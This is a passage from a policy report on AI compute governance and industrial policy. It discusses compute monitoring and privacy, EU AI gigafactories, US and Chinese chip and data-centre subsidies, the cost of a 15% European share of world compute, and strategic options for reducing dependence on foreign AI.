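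Regulators could keep the training threshold as a first filter, as *Beyond Training* recommends, and regulate large-scale inference separately. Someone who wants to run thousands of AI agents still needs many chips, and a cloud company can see when a customer uses that many. Regulators would still be unable to reach a person running one downloaded model on private hardware.

### Privacy and the abuse of power

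Monitoring could reveal a company's research plans or a customer's private data, and a government database of the largest training runs would be an obvious target for spies. Sastry and colleagues want to limit monitoring to industrial-scale AI computing and have it reveal as little as possible. A technique called proof-of-learning might help. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and an inspector repeats a few randomly chosen steps to check that they lead from one copy to the next. The inspector can then estimate how much compute the run used without monitoring the whole run. Many methods of this kind still need research, and the inspector may still have to see some of the model and data.

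The amount of computing power that separates industrial from ordinary use is also rising as computing gets cheaper. At the chip speed and rental price that Sastry and colleagues used in 2024, a 10²⁶ run would have cost about $520 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, using the 8 megawatts in the table for 100 days would cost roughly $50 million. A fixed threshold will therefore cover smaller companies over time unless lawmakers combine it with a revenue test like California's.

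Monitoring and licensing can also strengthen those who already have power. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than newcomers, and may lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A remote switch that lets a government disable dangerous AI systems could also let it pressure an ally, or let a hacker cause damage. The EU would be especially exposed because most of its AI chips are American designs.

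Supporters can point out that a few companies already decide who can rent large amounts of compute, and the US government already decides who can buy the best chips, often case by case. Clear legal criteria and a right of appeal could restrain both better than current arrangements do. Sastry and colleagues also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, so that no single government or company can decide alone. But this would restrain the United States only if it agreed to share control, and it has less reason to agree while it has most of the chips.

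## Public programmes to add capacity and their effect on competitiveness

The United States, China and the EU all want more computing power at home, but they fund different things. The US government subsidises chip factories and leaves data centres to private companies. The Chinese government finances chipmakers and steers where data centres go. The EU has mostly bought computers for researchers and small companies, and is now trying to attract private money for much larger sites.

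| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | EU and national budgets, with private investors for the largest sites | Technology companies, with federal grants and tax credits for chip factories | State funds, local governments and technology companies |
| Main projects | Supercomputers, AI Factories, planned gigafactories | Private AI clusters, chip factories in Arizona and elsewhere | Chip factories, regional data-centre hubs |
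| Who may use the computers | Researchers, start-ups, companies, public bodies | Owners and paying customers | Owners, paying customers, state bodies |
| Results by December 2026 | JUPITER and other public machines; no gigafactory under construction | About 72% of the world's AI compute; 4 nm chips from Arizona | About 10% of the world's AI compute; its own AI chips |

DeHavilland, a political intelligence firm, considers the United States best placed to scale AI quickly, China to steer its adoption, and the EU to offer a trusted system based on rules. The EU's record so far fits that description, since its AI Act is in force while its largest computing sites are still out to tender.

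### From EuroHPC to gigafactories

EuroHPC, set up in 2018, pools EU and national money to buy supercomputers that few member states would buy alone. This part of the European effort has worked. According to EuroHPC JU, all of its operating machines were on the November 2026 TOP500 list, including a new upgrade to Italy's Leonardo.

EuroHPC has also been setting up AI Factories, which add AI chips to supercomputing centres and help start-ups and small companies use them. Slides from EuroHPC JU put the investment at €2.6 billion for 19 factories in 16 countries. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, gives the maximum size of each factory as 25,000 H100-equivalents.

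The gigafactories would be several times larger. In July 2026 EuroHPC invited consortia to build and run up to seven of them. EuroHPC and several European countries will buy computing time from the winners, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Start-ups, established companies, universities and public authorities are to have access to train, fine-tune and run AI models (ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026)).

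Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports minimum sizes of 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, or 600,000 in total. If all the chips were B300s, they would be equivalent to 1.5 million H100s and draw about 840 megawatts. One American site, Colossus 2, already has more than 550,000 chips.

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sites would more than double the EU's AI compute. That is plausible relative to the EU's present stock, but the Commission aims to have them running by mid-2028 (*EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, Euronews, 2026). If the world's capacity only doubles by then, from about 66 gigawatts at the end of 2026, the seven sites will have around 0.6% of it.

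The planned budget of €30 billion is about right for sites of this size. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Colossus 2 implies $38 million per megawatt, and at that rate 840 megawatts would cost $32 billion. But little of the money is certain. Under the plan, up to €10 billion would come from EU and national budgets and at least €20 billion from private investors. Open Future counts only about €1 billion as a firm EU commitment, which member states are supposed to match. Any further EU money depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

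Of the €200 billion for AI that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in February 2025, €150 billion was an industry pledge and €50 billion came from an EU initiative (Open Future, *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?*, 2026).

The programme has also been slow. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories, and the first Nvidia chips arrived at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. By December the Texas site was running an estimated 100,000 of them, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report, while the Commission was still preparing its call. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. EuroHPC has since extended the deadline, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists dates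 of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

### Subsidies for chip factories

The European Chips Act of 2023 set a goal for the EU to produce 20% of the world's chips by 2030, measured by value. The EU's share was then about 10%, and the Commission expected the market to double, so the goal meant quadrupling production. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, judged that the EU was very unlikely to reach the goal and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7%. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the €86 billion in expected funding, so it had little say over what companies and national governments built.

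Germany offered about €10 billion towards a leading-edge Intel factory in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in July 2025. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with up to €5 billion in German aid, but it will make older types of chips, mainly for cars and industry. Its output will count towards the EU's target of a 20% share of global chip production, but will not include AI processors.

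In September 2025 all 27 member states called for a revised Chips Act, whose aims would include making the EU indispensable in the supply chain. The Chips JU, the EU's chip research partnership, has turned towards AI hardware. In *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a Commission presentation on the partnership's work programme, Ceccarelli (2026) puts Europe's dependence on foreign AI technology at about 100%. He wants European capacity for everything from chip design to complete racks.

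The American CHIPS Act of 2022 has done more for AI. It provided $39 billion for factories, plus a tax credit of 25% of the investment, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. TSMC received a grant of $6.6 billion and has since promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where its first plant makes 4 nm wafers. The grant is only 4% of that sum, so the tax credit, the threat of tariffs and American customers' wish for a local supplier probably mattered more.

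In August 2025 the US government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company. The deal lets taxpayers share in any recovery, but it brought Intel no additional money and no new customers. A month earlier, Intel had warned that it might abandon its most advanced future process if it couldn't find a large outside customer. TSMC can expand in Arizona with much less risk because Nvidia, Apple and AMD already buy its chips.

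### American data centres and their neighbours

American technology companies need little public money to build data centres. BCG estimates that the largest ones invested more than $400 billion in 2025, compared with $63 billion by their Chinese counterparts, and will invest more than $800 billion in 2026. Some of that pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but at the 2026 rate the American companies spend as much as the gigafactories' entire budget about every 16 days.

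States compete for these projects with tax breaks, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues value at about $338 million over the life of a 100-megawatt site. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs the same site about $550 million. Companies should therefore care more about how soon they can get electricity than about taxes or the cost of electricity, which is usually less than a tenth of a site's revenue.

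Electricity supply also delays American projects. A new power source took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. Many companies therefore generate their own power. The first Colossus site, for example, uses gas turbines with a capacity of roughly 460 megawatts. Using turbines can save a year or more, but they cost more to run than a grid connection, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028.

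Noise, water use, turbine pollution and rising electricity bills have turned many residents against data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opponents had blocked or, more often, delayed by March 2025. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, the United States ranks second of ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay to its projects would also put it behind Finland, Canada and India.

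### State funds, western hubs and electricity in China

China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014 and added a package of up to $47.5 billion in 2024, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. State investors helped finance SMIC and CXMT, which few private investors would have supported on that scale while foreign chips were better and easy to buy. Despite this funding, China still could not buy EUV machines. The spending also led to waste and corruption, and the head of the main national fund came under investigation in 2022.

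China's main data-centre programme, "East Data, West Computing", began in 2022. Most of the country's users live in the crowded east, but the west has cheap land and plenty of wind and sunshine. The programme therefore directs investment to eight regional hubs, several of them in the west. One includes Horinger, where Huawei has its large AI site. By mid-2024 the hubs had room for about 1.95 million standard racks, according to the National Data Administration, but only about 63% were in use. This shows that government can build capacity faster than customers fill it, but it is weak evidence about AI chips because most of these racks hold ordinary servers.

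China has much less trouble with electricity. It generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024, and its output grew by about 600 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year. Data centres drawing one gigawatt continuously use 8.8 TWh a year, so that growth could power almost 70 gigawatts of data centres if nothing else needed it. Some western provinces have also cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips, which partly makes up for the chips' lower efficiency.

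The Chinese government also creates demand for domestic chips. BCG reports that state-funded data centres must use them. This gives Huawei customers and practice, but it leaves everyone who depends on those data centres with slower and more troublesome machines.

### What a 15% share would take

In November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) describes this as an EU target, but the Commission has so far promised only to review the envoy's recommendations, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). In September, a group including the Nobel economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same share and deadline, according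 to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026).

Europe 2031 forecasts that, without a change of policy, Europe will have almost 21 of the world's 373 gigawatts by 2031. The table compares this forecast with a 15% share in the same year. The costs are again based on $38 million per megawatt, or about €33 billion per gigawatt.

| | End of 2026 | 2031, default | 2031, 15% share |
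|---|---|---|---|
| World | about 66 GW | 373 GW | 373 GW |
| Europe | 2 GW | 21 GW | 56 GW |
| Europe's share | 3% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Capacity Europe adds after 2026 | | 19 GW | 54 GW |
| Cost of adding it | | €630 billion | €1.8 trillion |

"Europe" includes Norway and the United Kingdom. Europe 2031 forecasts that Norway will have 9% of European capacity in 2031 and the United Kingdom at most 9%, so the EU alone would have 17 to 19 gigawatts, or about 5% of the world total.

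The default forecast could easily be wrong in either direction. It rests on announced projects, and the ten largest of the 101 that AI World lists make up more than half of the planned capacity. If half of the capacity in those ten were never built, Europe would lose at least a quarter of its expected total and end up with about 4% of the world's. The forecast could also be too low. It shows Europe's share rising to 8% in 2028 and then falling, which may partly be because companies have yet to announce sites that will open in 2030 or 2031.

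The envoy's date makes the 15% share harder to reach than it appears from the table. Europe 2031 projects that world capacity will grow by a quarter in 2031, which implies about 300 gigawatts in 2030. Europe would need 15% of that, or 45 gigawatts. Its capacity would have to grow about 2.2-fold every year for four years, while the world's grew less than 1.5-fold a year.

Running 56 gigawatts continuously would use about 490 TWh a year, roughly 15% of the electricity that the EU, Norway and the United Kingdom now generate. Connecting sites to the grid is a more immediate problem than generating the power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large site takes 42 months from approval to operation in Germany, 34 in the United Kingdom and 24 in the United States. The envoy says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*,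 2026). A German site approved at the end of that period would open in late 2031, too late for the target.

Faster permits would cost governments little. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends special compute zones with simpler rules, and France has already identified sites with power and permits largely arranged. Old industrial sites in Germany and Poland also have large grid connections that data centres could take over. The EU has not decided how much environmental protection it would give up for speed. In June 2026 the Commission said it would develop minimum energy standards for data centres (The Irish Times, *EU plans energy standards for data centres*, 2026). But a draft that leaked in November makes new green commitments voluntary, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

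NewsIreland.EU reports an EU estimate that keeping up in AI will cost around €500 billion, most of it private. At €33 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 15 gigawatts of data centre capacity, less than Europe 2031 projects Europe will add anyway. The €500 billion is also meant to cover minerals, chips and energy. Either the EU is assuming much cheaper data centres or its budget is inconsistent with the 15% target.

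About 80% of the construction cost recurs, because it goes on chips and other computing equipment that operators replace every three to six years. If they replaced this equipment every five years, keeping 56 gigawatts up to date would cost about €300 billion a year.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips now earn nearly $200 million a month per 100 megawatts. At that rate, 56 gigawatts would earn about $1.3 trillion a year, or around 5% of the combined GDP of the EU, Norway and the United Kingdom. Prices will probably fall as supply grows, and foreign companies could rent much of the capacity, as OpenAI plans to do in Norway. But unless European customers spent far more on AI than they do now, Europe would mostly be hosting other regions' computing.

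Chipmakers already produce about as much as they can, so Europe 2031 assumes that chips for Europe would come out of other regions' shares. To reach 15% of world capacity in 2031, Europe would need about 18% of all the capacity added after 2026. Europe 2031 expects most of Europe's gain to come from the United States' share, which would fall by about nine percentage points.

Europe could most easily get so many American chips by letting American hyperscalers install them. It would then reach 15% if capacity is counted by location, but the US government would keep authority over the companies running much of it. A target for European-owned capacity would be far harder to meet, and it is unclear whether the envoy's 15% means capacity that Europe owns or only hosts.

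### Customers for the gigafactories

Sieker argues that the Commission is wrong to start with the supply of chips. Its plans assume that Europe lacks AI companies because it lacks chips, but the chips will also need users. Operators of large clusters either sign up an anchor customer, usually a leading AI developer that takes most of the site's capacity, or rent smaller amounts to many clients.

An anchor customer is hard to find in Europe. By October 2025 developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, of which 28 were American and two European. Both European models came from the French company Mistral, which already has plans for a large cluster with another supplier. A gigafactory with 100,000 B300s, running at 40% of its rated 8-bit speed, could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 14 hours. Keeping even one gigafactory busy would require a developer planning much larger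 training runs, or a great many users.

Renting to many clients avoids this problem, but a single site would need 12,500 of them if each wanted one server with eight chips. The site would also compete with "neoclouds", companies such as Nebius and CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips, often cheaply. Several neoclouds are European, so a gigafactory could not rely on being European to attract customers. Sieker therefore thinks that gigafactories should offer help and ready-made software as well as chips, and that bidders should have to show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent.

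The 2026 tender partly addresses Sieker's concern, because EuroHPC and the participating countries will be customers. But they cannot afford to fill the sites for long. At current prices, the seven sites' 840 megawatts would rent for about $20 billion a year. The roughly €2 billion that now looks firm would buy all of that capacity for about six weeks, and the full €10 billion for about seven months.

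Sieker's warning looked stronger in October 2025 than it does now. Chips have since become so scarce that an operator with 100,000 B300s and the power to run them would have little trouble renting them out. But the gigafactories will not open before 2028, by which time the shortage may be over. An operator would be fairly safe from a glut if it had signed long contracts before building, but not if it had counted on finding customers later.

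### Computing power, revenue and growth

Chinese AI companies earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and China has about a seventh of the AI compute of the United States. More computing power probably increases revenue to some extent, since a developer without enough chips has to turn customers away. But revenue also pays for chips, and these figures don't show how large either effect is.

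Price differences explain much of the revenue gap. In May 2026 China's top model, Kimi K2.6, cost $1.71 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $11.25, according to BCG. If those prices were typical, Chinese companies with a tenth of American companies' revenue would be selling about two-thirds as many tokens. BCG also cites a projection that China would process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much an economy uses AI. These figures do not mean that China is ahead, because a token from a small, cheap model may be worth less than one from a leading model.

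China's government puts a lot of weight on the use of AI. Its "AI+" programme aims for more than 70% penetration of AI agents and AI-enabled devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China also installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Nobody has yet shown how much these targets and purchases raise productivity. If they do, China will have gained a good deal from AI with a small share of the world's compute.

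Building data centres can add to GDP directly, but by less than the amount spent. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. But GDP includes only what a country produces. When an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100,000 and so do imports, which statisticians subtract. The United States gets some of the money back because Nvidia, which keeps most of the price of its chips as gross profit, is American.

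If computing equipment accounts for the usual 80% of the cost, about €24 billion of the gigafactories' €30 billion will go on hardware, nearly all of it from foreign suppliers, because Europe has no equivalent of Nvidia. The remaining €6 billion will pay for buildings, cooling and electrical systems, much of which European companies can supply. ASML also gains a little whenever TSMC needs more of its machines. Beyond that, the programme will help the EU economy only if European companies use the sites to do something they could not have done by renting computing capacity elsewhere.

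Hosting data centres has other benefits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can tax a data centre on its territory, inspect it and set rules about where data may go. They also expect plentiful local computing to attract researchers. That is plausible for companies that train models, but a hospital or a machine-tool maker can use a data centre in another country almost as easily as one nearby.

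For most of the economy, access to AI and skill in using it therefore seem to matter more than where the chips are. The envoy himself says the winner will be the society "best at putting AI to work in a responsible way", not the region with the most powerful AI. This is a better argument for his proposals on health care, farming and manufacturing than for a 15% share of the world's compute.

### Owning the chain, holding one step or renting

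A government could respond to its dependence on foreign AI by trying to own the full supply chain, controlling one step that everyone else depends on, or renting computing power and concentrating on applications. Real policies mix these strategies, but money spent on one is not available for the others.

Owning the full supply chain gives the best protection against a foreign embargo. China has the strongest case for it, because the United States already restricts what it can buy and its home market is large enough to support several chipmakers. Yet after more than a decade of state support for the industry, Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. The case is much weaker for the EU. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that full self-sufficiency in every region would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. Even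 the United States imports most of its AI hardware. If the EU tried to make everything itself, it could spend its money on inferior chips while its companies fell behind competitors with better ones.

Holding one indispensable step in the supply chain costs far less than building the whole chain, and the EU already holds one through ASML. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* recommends treating digital sovereignty "as leverage, not autarky", and Aghion and Vestager's group wants an alliance of willing member states to use Europe's strong positions. Europe would not have to cut off supplies if the threat of doing so were enough to keep other countries selling it chips and AI services.

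ASML gives the EU little leverage over Washington, mainly because the company relies on American technology. An embargo would also work slowly, while an American cloud company can disconnect a customer within minutes. Leverage over future chips provides no computing power today. The EU could strengthen its position by supporting other parts of the supply chain where it leads, such as mirrors and lasers.

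Renting computing power is the cheapest strategy. *The smart second mover*, by Saa-Requejo and a co-author, calls joining the race for computing power a costly mistake. Nobody knows yet whether most of the profit from AI will go to chipmakers, model developers or the companies that use AI. Europe also has high energy prices and a small technology sector, so it would enter the most expensive part of the race at a disadvantage. If models keep getting cheaper, a European manufacturer can buy them from whoever offers the best price and make its money on the machines it builds with them.

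Von der Leyen has warned that if Europe relies on foreign AI, its progress "will be at the mercy of others". In June 2026, days after Anthropic released a public version of its Claude Mythos model, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national. Anthropic had to suspend the model for all customers, according to BCG. A European company that had built its products around the model would have lost access overnight.

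This is a good reason to have some computing power under European control, but it doesn't require 15% of the world's. Suppose the EU wanted a reserve that could run a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3 if American companies stopped serving it. If each copy ran on 16 B300s to leave room for users' requests, a site the size of the imaginary one in Dublin could run 625 copies. If each handled 200 requests at once, the site could handle 125,000 at once. Twenty such sites could handle 2.5 million and would draw about 280 megawatts, a third of what the gigafactories would use.

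Such a reserve would have limits. AI agents that work for hours would need much more capacity than people asking occasional questions. The best open-weight models are Chinese and several months behind the leading American ones. The EU would also have to own the sites or buy capacity from European operators, so that US government orders would not apply to them. But hospitals, public offices and power companies would still be better off with an older model that keeps running than with a better one that a foreign government can switch off.
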